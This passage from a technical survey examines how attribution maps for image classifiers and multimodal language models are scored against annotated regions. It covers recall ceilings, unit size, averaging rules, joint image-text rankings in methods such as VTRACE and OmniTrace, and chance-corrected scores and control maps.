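If the evaluator ranks patches by their number of marked pixels and keeps only each method's top patch, the methods tie, because both choose the centre, which is one of the object's four patches. This makes the budgets equal but discards every difference between the maps. With a budget of four patches, method A would have 100% recall again. Method B would have to choose its other three patches from eight that all score zero, and its recall would average 53% if it chose them at random.

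### The ceiling on recall

No method could have scored more than 25% with one patch. In general, a selection of *k* units can't contain more than *k* units of the region, or more units than the region has:

$$|S \cap G| \leq \min(k, |G|)$$

Dividing both sides by $|G|$ gives the ceiling:

$$\text{Recall} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{k}{|G|}\right)$$

Selecting 16 pixels of a 22-pixel object gives a recall of at most 73%, which method B achieved. Its 25% recall for the top patch is also the highest possible with one patch.

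The next table applies the formula to PaliGemma's grid of 256 tokens, with a budget of 51 tokens (20%).

| Region | Average recall of a random selection | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 tokens (5%) | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| 51 tokens (20%) | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 102 tokens (40%) | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| 205 tokens (80%) | 20% | 25% | 100% |

For the largest region, only five percentage points separate a perfect selection from a random one. Two methods with the same budget have the same recall ceiling on an image, so the ceiling can't reverse their order there, but it can make a good method look barely better than a poor one.

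If methods select the same number of units but their units differ in size, their maximum possible recall differs too. Suppose an object covers 40 of PaliGemma's tokens, or 7,840 pixels. A method that selects its top ten units can reach a recall of at most about 0.1% if the units are pixels, 25% if they are tokens, and 100% if they are superpixels of 784 pixels each.

The smallest budget is a single unit. The Point-in-Box score in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) is the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the object's box. A patch's score is its similarity to the vector that represents the whole image. Because Point-in-Box is a hit rate, it can reach 100%, whereas recall computed from the same single patch could not exceed 2% for a box of 50 patches.

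### Small, medium and large objects

Recall from a fixed budget of tokens can fall as objects get larger, even if the tokens are ranked equally well. In *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow*, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured recall by object size on RefCOCO, a dataset of phrases that each describe one object in a photograph. They selected the top 20% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's visual tokens in two ways.

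Both methods start from the attention between each visual token and the text tokens in every layer of the language model. One selects the tokens with the most attention. The other computes the entropy of each token's attention across the layers, which is low if a few layers account for most of the attention and high if it is spread evenly. Liu and colleagues had noticed that tokens on relevant objects tend to be highly active in certain layers, so this method selects the tokens with the lowest entropy. The table gives the share of object tokens that each selection contained.

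| Selection | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest attention | 28.8% | 25.1% | 21.2% |
| Lowest entropy | 49.7% | 41.4% | 31.0% |

Liu and colleagues consider the drop for large objects reasonable because such objects may cover more than 20% of the tokens. They don't give the average size of the objects in each group alongside these results, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the ceiling on recall, but it could be most of it. If every large object covered 40% of the tokens, the ceiling would be 50%. The low-entropy selection would then be 11 points above the 20% expected by chance, out of a possible 30, or 37% of the way from chance to the ceiling. For small objects, with a ceiling of 100%, it is 29.7 points above chance out of a possible 80, which is also 37%. On this assumption, the ranking would be equally good for small and large objects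 despite a difference of almost 19 points in recall. The result for medium objects would fit the same pattern if they covered about 26% of the tokens.

The ceiling doesn't explain the low recall of attention-based selection in the same way. Under the same assumption, its recall would be 11% of the way from chance to the ceiling for small objects and only 4% for large ones. Its recall of 21.2% for large objects is close to the 20% that a random fifth of the tokens would average, so it is weak evidence for Liu and colleagues' interpretation that the model can reasonably "see" the objects.

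Precision can move in the opposite direction from recall, because it equals recall multiplied by the region's size and divided by the budget. If small objects covered 5% of the tokens and large ones 40%, the low-entropy selection would have a precision of about 12% for small objects and 62% for large ones. Someone who saw only the precision would conclude that this selection works best on large objects.

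Comparing the two selections within each size group is fairer because both have the same budget and objects. The low-entropy selection does better in all three groups, though its lead shrinks from 20.9 points to 9.8. The ceiling may account for part of this as well.

Small objects are also more sensitive to their position on the grid. Under the any-overlap rule, the 20 by 20 pixel box in the previous section covered either four patches or nine. A square 20 patches wide covers 400 patches if it lines up with the grid and 441 if it is offset in both directions, an increase of about 10%. If the number of correct tokens stays the same, a slight shift can therefore lower recall much more for a small object than for a large one.

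### Averaging over images

A benchmark has to combine the results for many images, and there are two common ways to average recall. Let $h_j$ be the number of region units that the method finds in image *j*, and $|G_j|$ the size of the region in that image. For *n* images, the per-image average and the pooled average are

$$\text{Per image} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{h_j}{|G_j|} \qquad\qquad \text{Pooled} = \frac{\sum_j h_j}{\sum_j |G_j|}$$

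The per-image average gives every image the same weight. The pooled average treats all the regions as one large region, so an image's weight is proportional to the size of its region. Suppose a benchmark has two images of 256 tokens each, one with an object of 10 tokens and the other with an object of 100. Methods C and D may each select 51 tokens per image.

| Method | Found in small object | Found in large object | Recall, per image | Recall, pooled |
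|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9 of 10 | 30 of 100 | 60% | 35% |
| D | 4 of 10 | 44 of 100 | 42% | 44% |

Method C scores 18 points higher than method D when the evaluator averages per image, but 8 points lower after pooling. The large object makes up 91% of the pooled region, so method D's 14 extra tokens there outweigh the five it loses on the small object. Pooling also lowers the highest possible score with these budgets from about 76% to about 55%.

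Pooling tokens across images measures the share of all relevant tokens that a method recovers. The per-image average better reflects how the method does on a typical image, but small regions make it noisy because recall for a one-token region can only be 0% or 100%.

The choice of unit affects the weights in the pooled average. Take the 20 by 20 box from the previous section and a square of 112 by 112 pixels aligned with the 14-pixel grid. In pixels, the square counts 31 times as much as the box. In patches, for the two box positions considered earlier, it counts 7 or 16 times as much under the any-overlap rule and 16 or 64 times as much under the majority rule. Image resolution has a similar effect. If a model reads one photograph as 256 tokens and another as 1,024, an object that fills a quarter of the second photograph gets four times the weight of one that fills a quarter of the first.

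### Map resolution and localization scores

These examples show what can happen, but not how much resolution matters for real attribution maps. The best evidence comes from image classifiers, which label images and don't process text. In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested five attribution methods on 11 classifiers and three datasets with pixel masks. They mainly asked whether larger models produce maps that match the masks better. The largest model in a family was significantly better than the smaller ones in only 11 of 90 comparisons.

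Their results also allow a comparison between coarse and fine maps. Three of the methods score individual pixels: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP, a related method that averages over several starting images. Feature permutation swaps blocks of 16 by 16 pixels between images and measures how much the classifier's performance changes. Grad-CAM is coarser still in ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. Its map of a 224 by 224 pixel image has 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels.

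Cedro and Chlebus used rank accuracy, which sets the budget equal to the size of the region, so recall can reach 100%. The table gives their results for ResNet-18. The figures in brackets are the average share of the image that the masks cover, which is roughly what a random map would score.

| Method | Unit | Pets (29.7%) | COVID-19 X-rays (18.1%) | Collapsed-lung X-rays (1.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
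| Grad-CAM | 32 by 32 pixels | 36.8% | 25.8% | 1.4% |
| Feature permutation | 16 by 16 pixels | 31.3% | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| Integrated Gradients | Pixel | 34.7% | 22.8% | 2.9% |
| GradientSHAP | Pixel | 34.5% | 22.8% | 2.7% |
| Plain gradient | Pixel | 33.7% | 28.3% | 2.4% |

In ResNet-18, Grad-CAM ranks first on pets, where the masks are large, but falls behind all three pixel-level methods on collapsed lungs, where the average mask has 709 pixels, less than one Grad-CAM cell. Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients on pets in all nine convolutional networks and lost to it on collapsed lungs in eight of them, although the gap was sometimes as small as 0.1 points. Arras and colleagues had found a similar effect in CLEVR-XAI, where Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose sharply when they kept only large targets.

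These datasets differ in more than region size. ResNet-18 was also less accurate at recognising collapsed lungs than at the other two tasks, and Cedro and Chlebus suspect the models relied on cues outside the masks. If so, a faithful map would score badly at any resolution. All five methods did poorly on the collapsed-lung dataset, so the reversal is between scores close to zero.

Cedro and Chlebus accept that Grad-CAM's smooth maps may have an advantage on large masks, especially under scores that add up attribution, because they avoid the scattered noise of pixel-level methods. But they argue that resolution doesn't explain all the differences. Feature permutation is also coarse, yet its scores remained relatively stable between pretrained models and models trained from scratch, while Grad-CAM's varied considerably.

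The claim of stability is only partly right. For ResNet-50 on pets, pretraining raised Grad-CAM's rank accuracy from 37.3% to 45.8% and feature permutation's from 32.8% to 37.2%. For DenseNet-121 on COVID-19 X-rays, pretraining raised Grad-CAM's from 22.1% to 34.9% but lowered feature permutation's from 33.6% to 25.8%, though this pretrained model had not fully converged. The conclusion still holds, because pretraining doesn't change a map's resolution, so resolution can't explain these changes in score.

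The two vision transformers provide a more direct check because Grad-CAM and feature permutation both work on the same 14 by 14 grid, with one cell for each patch of 16 by 16 pixels. With the smaller transformer, feature permutation still scored 30.2% on COVID-19 X-rays, compared with 19.5% for Grad-CAM. On pets the scores were 33.8% and 31.3%. The number of cells can't account for the gap, but some of it may come from enlarging the maps, since Grad-CAM's map is smooth and feature permutation's has visible squares. Grad-CAM also has no standard form in transformers.

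None of this measures how much resolution contributes, which would require changing the resolution of one method on one model. *FeatUp* (2024) comes close by training a component to enlarge a vision transformer's internal features from 14 by 14 to 224 by 224, then computing class activation maps from the enlarged features. The paper argues that ordinary class activation maps can't resolve small objects and reports more precise maps after the enlargement. However, it scores the maps by how much the highlighted areas affect the classifier's output, so the result doesn't show how much recall would improve.

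### Coarse and fine maps for different tasks

The best resolution may depend on what the map is for. *Controlling Explanatory Heatmap Resolution and Semantics via Decomposition Depth* (2016) produces coarse and fine maps from the same model by stopping relevance propagation at a chosen layer and projecting the scores directly onto the pixels that feed into each unit. The coarse maps show which regions the classifier responds to, and the fine maps show which local details it responds to, such as edges and textures. The paper suggests that a doctor could use a coarse map to locate malignant tissue and a fine one to check the basis for the classifier's decision.

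*Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* (2019) favours fine maps for tissue images, because a coarse map can miss structures smaller than its grid cells. A researcher can also evaluate a fine map at several scales by pooling it, but can't recover fine detail from a coarse map.

In an older experiment, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether attribution maps helped people predict the output of image classifiers. They recruited 1,150 online participants. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most conditions, an attribution map, then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. The utility score divides the accuracy of participants who studied maps by that of participants who never saw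 them, so a score of 1 means the maps made no difference.

| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 |

The classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, a large, coarse feature, and the two coarse methods, Grad-CAM and occlusion, helped most. The leaf classifier seemed to use veins and leaf edges, and the plain gradient rose from last place to a tie for first. Colin and colleagues suggest that methods suit features of similar granularity. In a third task, with photographs of two fox species, none of the methods helped significantly.

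The evidence for a match between method and task is much stronger for huskies and wolves than for leaves. On leaves, only the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better than no map, but their lead over the coarse methods was at most 0.03. SmoothGrad, which scores single pixels, helped significantly on both tasks, so fine resolution doesn't prevent a method from revealing a coarse feature. Colin and colleagues think SmoothGrad's averaging removes noise that would otherwise break up large regions.

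### Measured and calculated reversals

The reversals between methods A and B and between methods C and D are calculations, so they prove that the unit and the averaging rule can reverse a ranking, but not that this happens often with real maps. The reversal between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients was measured, but it occurred between different datasets, with the pixel as the unit throughout.

Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight image classifiers. Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ scored highest against bounding boxes on convolutional networks and most vision transformers. After using more detailed pixel masks, they concluded that these high scores mostly reflected saturation (the box score was too easy to max out) rather than accurate localization. A broad map can easily have its peak somewhere in a large box. However,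 the box test appears to have used the pointing game and the mask test relevance mass, so the metric may have changed along with the annotation.

Changing only the score can also change which method ranks first. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) compares attribution maps for a detector of AI-generated images on 200 images. Occlusion had the highest relevance mass, at 28.7%, while a map that combines several methods had the highest average precision, at 46.6%. A map that highlights only the centre did about as well on average precision, so the combined map's lead is weak evidence of its quality.

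Xiong and colleagues produced the clearest measured reversal in recall for multimodal models by tuning thresholds, and they too counted only pixels. A literature search, which was not exhaustive, found no study that computes recall in pixels, patches and tokens from the same multimodal model's attribution maps and compares the resulting rankings.

One obstacle is the lack of suitable annotations. Yuan and colleagues evaluate their method only by removing and restoring parts of the input, because no labels show which image regions or question tokens contributed to a model's written reasoning. This obstacle is smaller for short answers about a single object, because RefCOCO supplies the object's outline, which an evaluator can convert to patches or tokens. Liu and colleagues used RefCOCO to compute token recall for two rankings, but they didn't report pixel recall for the same selections, so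 we can't tell from their results whether the gap between the rankings would change if recall were measured in pixels.

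## Attribution over image and text tokens together

A model's answer depends on both the image and the words of the question, so several attribution methods rank image and text tokens together by score (a joint ranking). Both kinds then count toward the fixed number of top-ranked tokens used to measure recall of the annotated image region. If text tokens fill the top places, recall falls, even if the order among the image tokens stays the same.

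### One budget for two kinds of token

Suppose an image has six tokens with scores of 8, 7, 5, 2, 1 and 1, and the annotated region covers the first three. The question has four tokens with scores of 20, 14, 11 and 3. The method may select four tokens.

| Ranking | Scores of the selected tokens | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens only | 8, 7, 5, 2 | 100% | 75% |
| Joint | 20, 14, 11, 8 | 33% | 25% |
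| Joint, with image scores tripled | 24, 21, 20, 15 | 100% | 75% |

In the joint ranking, three text tokens leave room for only one image token. Tripling the image scores restores full recall without changing which image tokens the method prefers. In general, if text takes *m* of the *k* places, the ceiling on recall falls to

$$\text{Recall} \leq \min\left(1, \frac{k-m}{|G|}\right)$$

Precision falls as well, because text tokens can't lie inside a box on the image, so each one selected counts as a miss. This penalty is unfair if the model relied on those tokens, as it often must to determine which part of the image is relevant. A joint ranking can therefore have low recall and still be faithful to the model. To check whether it is, a researcher needs an independent measure of how much each modality contributed.

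Attention is a poor measure of the balance between image and text. *When Language Overrules* (2025) found that image tokens together received 54.4% of the attention to the input in the late layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The paper's index of text dominance was still 33, because the image's share was spread over far more tokens. Ranking individual tokens by attention would put text first, even though the image received more attention in total.

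The same paper sorted exam-style questions by how strongly LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention favoured text, then removed the images. Accuracy fell by 20 points in the fifth of questions where attention favoured text most, and rose by 5 points in the fifth where it favoured text least.

*Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) measures each modality's contribution with Shapley values instead. It computes a value $\phi_j$ for every input token and defines the image's share as

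$$\text{V-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in \text{image}} |\phi_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{text}} |\phi_j|}$$

To treat the modalities fairly, the paper gives them sequences of similar length by dividing the image into more, smaller patches when the text is longer. Patch size can affect the result, since a large patch may hide positive and negative contributions that would both count if the patch were split.

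### How VTRACE builds a joint ranking

Yuan and colleagues designed their method, VTRACE, partly to stop text from crowding out the image. In one of their examples, a model correctly counts two dogs, but two earlier methods include no image patches in their top ten tokens. Many of those tokens are option letters, punctuation and words from the question. VTRACE includes seven image patches in its top ten.

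It starts by measuring the direct contribution of each token to each later one. In every attention head, token *i* passes a vector $f_i$ to token *j*, with a weight $\alpha_{ji}$. For input tokens, VTRACE subtracts the average vector of all tokens in the same modality, which leaves $\tilde f_i$, the part that distinguishes this token from the others. It then measures how far this part points in the same direction as $\Delta_j$, the total change that attention makes to token *j*:

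$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\left[\sum_h \alpha_{ji}^{(\ell,h)} \langle \tilde f_i^{(\ell,h)}, \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rangle\right]_+}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(\ell)}\rVert}$$

Here *L* is the number of layers, *h* runs over the heads, and the plus sign means that negative values become zero.

The next step adds indirect contributions. An image patch may influence a word in the model's written reasoning, which then influences the answer. VTRACE divides *W* by its largest entry to get $\hat W$, multiplies the links along each path and sums over all paths:

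$$R = \hat W + \hat W^2 + \hat W^3 + \dots = (I - \hat W)^{-1} - I$$

The sum is finite because tokens can only influence later tokens. Suppose a patch has a direct link of 0.01 to the answer. It also has a link of 0.1 to each of three words, and each word has a link of 0.5 to the answer. Every path through a word contributes 0.05, so the total is 0.16, compared with 0.05 for the strongest single path. A token's score is its total contribution to the chosen output, multiplied by one plus the total contribution it receives from earlier tokens.

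In the earlier example of the police officer's cap, the evidence reaches the answer through words such as "wearing" and "badge". The sum over all paths ranks the cap 2nd of 176 patches, while the strongest path ranks it 51st and direct attribution ranks it 164th. With a budget of 20%, or 35 patches, only the sum over all paths would select the cap. Including longer paths also raises the image's share of the credit for an answer, from 0.7% with direct links alone to 8.5% with all paths.

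Even 8.5% leaves most of the credit with text, so VTRACE finally rescales the image scores. It replaces all image tokens with padding and records $D_I$, the fall in the log-probability of the response. It does the same for the question ($D_T$) and for both together ($D_{IT}$). A two-player Shapley split then divides the joint effect:

$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T) \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I)$$

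VTRACE multiplies every image score by one factor, $\lambda$, so that the image's share of the total score matches its share of the measured effect:

$$\lambda = \frac{\phi_I}{\phi_T} \cdot \frac{\text{sum of text scores}}{\text{sum of image scores}}$$

Suppose that in the example above, the log-probability falls by 4 without the image, by 3 without the question and by 5 without both. Then $\phi_I$ is 3 and $\phi_T$ is 2. The text scores add up to 48 and the image scores to 24, so $\lambda$ is 3/2 × 2 = 3, which gives the tripling shown in the table. If either contribution is zero or negative, VTRACE leaves the scores unchanged.

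### Image-only and joint results

Yuan and colleagues tested VTRACE on six sets of visual reasoning questions. They removed tokens in score order over about 20 steps, blurring parts of the image or replacing question tokens with padding. They also started from a fully degraded input and restored the tokens in the same order. After each step, they measured the likelihood of the model's original response. The image-only test changes only the image, while the joint test ranks and changes both image and question tokens.

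The table averages the results for Qwen3-VL-8B over the six sets. Each number is the area under the likelihood curve, so lower values are better for removal and higher values are better for restoration. FlashTrace, one of the baselines, follows influence back through the written reasoning for a limited number of steps.

| Method | Image-only removal | Image-only restoration | Joint removal | Joint restoration |
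|---|---|---|---|---|
| VTRACE | 0.338 | 0.636 | 0.182 | 0.614 |
| FlashTrace | 0.382 | 0.585 | 0.224 | 0.573 |
| AttnLRP | 0.376 | 0.585 | 0.240 | 0.549 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.414 | 0.584 | 0.290 | 0.533 |

The three baselines are practically tied on image-only restoration but clearly separated in the joint test. AttnLRP is slightly ahead of FlashTrace on image-only removal but behind it on joint removal. Including text therefore affects how the methods compare, even when no annotated region is involved.

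VTRACE has the best result in every column, although not on every model and dataset. On InternVL3.5-8B, for example, Attention Rollout did slightly better than VTRACE at image-only restoration for one set of puzzles (0.622 against 0.617).

These numbers measure the likelihood of a response as parts of the input are removed and restored. They don't measure overlap with a marked region, so they can't show whether VTRACE would have higher recall of an annotated object. Removing the indirect paths lowered joint restoration from 0.610 to 0.470, while removing the rescaling lowered it only to 0.602, so the rescaling seems to contribute less than the paths. Its effect on recall could be much larger, as the small example shows, because it directly controls how many image tokens fit into the budget.

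### One word, the answer or the whole response

The appropriate region also depends on the attribution target. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* shows a photograph of a plate and a fork. If the target is the word "fork", a box around the fork is a reasonable region. If the target is a caption that mentions both objects, an accurate map should also cover the plate, but scoring it against the fork box would count that coverage as an error.

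The final answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model describes a goal net and a ball, rules out other sports, concludes that the sport is soccer and then writes "B". By that point, the model can get the letter from its own text and the list of options. Direct attribution for the letter may therefore assign little to the image, while attribution for the whole response includes the words that describe the net.

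VTRACE can explain anything from one token to the complete response. Its main evaluation uses the complete response, and several of its illustrations use the final answer. Attributing every generated token instead of one short span raised the median running time only from 0.24 to 0.26 seconds. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when VTRACE relies on the model's written reasoning, it can miss important parts of the image that the reasoning doesn't clearly reflect.

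GLIMPSE avoids the competition between modalities by producing separate maps of the image and the prompt for the whole response. Shen weights each generated word by its connection to the prompt in the image map, and by its connection to the image in the prompt map. The weights also depend on the model's confidence in the word. Function words such as "is" and "of" often get high relevance, so Shen reduces their weight when displaying which words matter, but keeps it in the overall maps because these words are important to the model's predictions and often produce clean maps.

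### Object words and function words in TAM and ERCR

*Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* treats function words in almost the opposite way. Its method, TAM, makes a map for each generated word and removes patterns shared with earlier words, so that the map for "fork" doesn't also highlight the plate. TAM can display image and text scores on a common scale, but the paper evaluates only the image part, using three scores that Liang and colleagues also use for ERCR.

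Object IoU is the average overlap between an object word's thresholded map and the object's mask. Function-word IoU assumes that a word such as "the" should highlight nothing. The correct region is then an all-background image, and the IoU reduces to the share of the image that stays below the threshold $b_i$:

$$\text{Object IoU} = \frac{1}{o}\sum_{i=1}^{o}\frac{|S_i \cap G_i|}{|S_i \cup G_i|} \qquad \text{Function-word IoU} = \frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u}\frac{|\{p : A_i(p) < b_i\}|}{N}$$

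Here *o* and *u* are the numbers of object words and function words, $A_i(p)$ is the score of position *p* for word *i*, and *N* is the number of positions. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{Combined IoU} = \frac{2 \times \text{Object IoU} \times \text{Function-word IoU}}{\text{Object IoU} + \text{Function-word IoU}}$$

The paper uses a harmonic mean because a method can get a high function-word IoU by highlighting almost nothing. On Qwen2-VL-2B, Attention Rollout scored 5.7% for objects and 96.5% for function words. Its ordinary average would be 51%, higher than TAM's 48%. The harmonic mean is 11% for Attention Rollout and 39% for TAM.

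Liang and colleagues compared ERCR, which combines maps from several grids, with TAM on captions for COCO photographs. The first two rows of the table give their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The last two are calculations that mix the methods' scores to separate the two sources of the gain.

| Scores | Object IoU | Function-word IoU | Combined IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAM | 27.7% | 61.4% | 38.1% |
| ERCR | 30.6% | 87.3% | 45.3% |
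| TAM for objects, ERCR for function words | 27.7% | 87.3% | 42.0% |
| ERCR for objects, TAM for function words | 30.6% | 61.4% | 40.9% |

ERCR gains 3 points in object IoU but 7 in the combined score because its function-word IoU rises by 26 points. That rise alone would add 3.9 points to the combined score, and the object improvement alone would add 2.7. More than half of the combined gain therefore comes from highlighting less of the image for words like "the". The lead may also be slightly smaller than it looks, because a variant that subtracts context in TAM's way scored 39.2% on this model in the paper's test of ERCR's components.

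In the same test, most of the function-word gain came from subtracting the context map. The plain map had a function-word IoU of 39.7%. Combining several grids raised it to 48.9%, while subtracting the context map raised it to 85.2%. The subtraction shrank the high-scoring area by 99.6% for function words and 88.1% for object words. It removed 58% of the score inside the object masks and 83% of the score outside them.

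An almost empty map is the right result only if the model didn't use the image to choose the word. This is doubtful for words such as "on" or "is", which may depend on how the objects are arranged. Shen's observation that function words often have meaningful maps supports this doubt. *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs* describes its scores as measures of plausibility rather than faithfulness. Separate evidence supports ERCR's maps of object words. On Qwen2-VL-2B, removing the highest-scoring 10% of the image lowered the log-probability of the word by 1.21 for ERCR and 0.94 for TAM, and the drop was also larger for ERCR on the three other models tested.

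### Passages and images in long documents

In long documents, text can serve as evidence for an answer as well as the question. *MULTATTNATTRIB* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that locates the source of a given answer in a document with text and images. It scores each 144-token window of text and each whole image by the average attention its tokens receive from eight selected attention heads.

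Tran and colleagues used 90 labelled examples to choose the heads. They replaced the correct evidence with content from another document and looked for the heads whose attention to that position fell the most. After putting all the scores on one scale from 0 to 1, they used the same examples to set separate thresholds of 0.185 for text and 0.005 for images. A single threshold of 0.185 would have excluded images that scored up to 37 times the image threshold.

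If a modality passes its threshold, the method cites the best text window, or every image that scores at least 80% as high as the best one. An image citation counts only if it is the correct image. For text, the evaluation compares the wording of the cited passage with that of the correct one. A similarity of at least 90% gets full credit, 60–90% gets half, and anything lower gets none. The evaluation then adjusts for length, so a citation that contains the correct passage but is twice as long has 100% recall and 50% precision.

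Precision averages these results over the citations, and recall averages them over the correct sources, so a passage and an image have equal weight however many tokens they contain. If the answer needs one of each and the method finds only the image, recall is 50%. The table gives F1 on 608 questions with Qwen3-VL-30B, grouped by where the evidence is.

| Method | Text | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
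| MultAttnAttrib | 59.6% | 77.6% | 58.2% |
| Prompting the model for sources | 48.5% | 61.7% | 49.3% |
| Numbered citations (MAVIS) | 76.4% | 60.1% | 54.4% |

MAVIS numbers the paragraphs and images and prompts the model to cite the numbers. It leads by 17 points on text and trails MultAttnAttrib by 17.5 on images, so the balance of text and images in a benchmark could decide which method ranks first. The choice between recall and F1 also affects the ranking. On image questions, prompting had higher recall than MultAttnAttrib (87.1% versus 80.4%) but lower precision (47.7% versus 75.0%).

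The correct sources are known because a language model wrote each question and answer from selected evidence. Two people judged each item in a sample of 689, and 91.9% of their judgements were that the evidence supported the answer. But they were told to accept partial support and were not asked to look for better evidence elsewhere in the document. Near-duplicate images caused 7 of the 15 lowest scores, because citing the wrong copy earns no credit.

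### Text, images, audio and video in OmniTrace

Audio and video make the differences in unit size even greater. *OmniTrace* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides the input into passages, whole images and roughly one-second pieces of audio or video. For each generated sentence, it scores a unit by adding up the attention that all the unit's tokens receive in the last third of the layers. It then adds up the sentence scores to get a score for the whole response.

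Adding up attention across tokens works better here than looking for the single strongest token, because one second of video may have hundreds of tokens, each with little attention. When Yan and colleagues instead selected the input position with the most attention for each generated token, about 98% of the selections were in the question text. Even when they considered only video positions, the selections agreed with human-marked seconds no better than chance.

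OmniTrace therefore excludes the question from the candidates. It labels a unit as evidence if its score is at least 1.5 times the average of the other units in the same modality, so high-scoring passages can't keep an image from being labeled. The evaluation against human-marked evidence uses the full rankings instead of these labels. For documents, each ranking puts 15 quotes (about ten passages and five images) in a single order.

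The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, computed here over units instead of pixels. The "top unit" columns show how often the highest-ranked unit was marked.

| Ranking | Video, AUROC | Video, top unit | Documents, AUROC | Documents, top unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniTrace | 63.7% | 23.0% | 82.9% | 69.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 60.4% | 28.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
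| Hiding one unit at a time | 54.9% | 30.9% | 72.1% | 65.7% |
| ContextCite | 56.6% | 34.2% | 74.3% | 64.2% |
| Random | 50.0% | 21.5% | 50.0% | 19.4% |

Embedding similarity compares the content of a unit with the response, and ContextCite estimates each unit's effect by hiding random combinations of units. OmniTrace agrees best with the human marks on documents. On video, it ranks first by AUROC but last among the four methods by its top unit, which is barely better than random. It finds the right part of a clip but not the exact second. The audio questions had no human-marked evidence, so there is no equivalent result for audio.

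Summing token scores favours units with more tokens, and an image has many more tokens than a passage. OmniTrace's summed scores for document quotes had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the number of tokens. Dividing each score by the number of tokens overcorrected and changed the correlation to −0.60. Images fell from 59% to 11% of the top-ranked quotes, although they made up 67% of the human-marked evidence. A version of OmniTrace that learns a weight for each attention head from the effects of hiding units reduced the correlation to 0.08. Its AUROC on documents was 81.5%, almost as high as with the plain sum.

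## Testing region scores against chance and against causal effect

OmniTrace's top-unit score on video would have looked like a modest success without the random ranking for comparison. Every region score needs a baseline like this, because even a map that contains no information about the model overlaps with the annotated region by chance.

### Correcting a score for chance

Suppose a method selects a share *b* of the image's units at random. The selection includes each unit of the annotated region with probability *b*, so its expected recall is *b*, whatever the region's size. A corrected score measures how far the method gets from this level towards full recall:

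$$\text{Corrected recall} = \frac{\text{Recall} - b}{1 - b}$$

If method E selects half the image and has a recall of 60%, its corrected recall is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 20%. If method F selects a tenth of the image and has a recall of 40%, its corrected recall is (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 33%. Method F does better relative to chance, even though its raw recall is lower. A negative value means the method does worse than random selection, and a method that selects the whole image gets 0/0, which is undefined. If the region is larger than the selection, the evaluator should replace the 1 in the denominator with the highest possible recall.

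Large selections can still inflate corrected recall, because the formula corrects for how much a method selects but not for where objects usually are. A method that selects 95% of every photograph, leaving out only the border, will cover most annotated objects completely and get a corrected recall of 100% on them. Random selections of the same size would average zero, because the formula penalizes their occasional misses heavily.

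Precision and IoU have chance levels too. The expected precision of a random selection is the region's share of the image. *From slides (through tiles) to pixels* (2023) derives the IoU of two independent random maps with values between 0 and 1, both cut at the threshold *t*:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1-t}{1+t}$$

At a threshold of 0.9, each map keeps a tenth of its pixels and the IoU is about 5%. At 0.5, it is 33%.

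An evaluator can also measure the chance level by putting random maps through the same steps as the real ones. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) does this for models that estimate from ultrasound videos how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Its overlap score is the map's precision against an expert's outline of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. Random maps scored 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children, whose ventricles fill less of the frame. Measuring the chance level is safer than calculating it when the processing favours some positions, for example if the maps never cover the black area around the ultrasound image. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, placing each map correctly inside the crop that the model receives raised the average precision of random maps from 13.1%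 to 17.5%.

Han and Kim report overlap as a multiple of chance, which is hard to compare across regions of different sizes. Four times chance is a perfect score if the region covers 25% of the image, but if it covers 5%, precision corrected for chance is only 16%.

### Control regions and control maps

Control regions and control maps test for explanations that a formula can't cover. Each keeps some features of the real comparison and removes others.

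| Control | What it keeps | Explanation it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | Budget and threshold | The method selected a lot |
| Shifted region | Size and shape of the region | The map is broad enough to overlap most regions of that shape |
| Size-matched random region | Area of the region | Any region of that area would score as well |
| Map shuffled between images | The method's usual pattern | The method highlights the same places in every image |
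| Map of the centre | Typical position of objects | Photographers put objects in the middle |
| Blank image | Question and model | The pattern doesn't depend on the image |
| Model with random weights | Image and architecture | The map doesn't depend on what the model learned |
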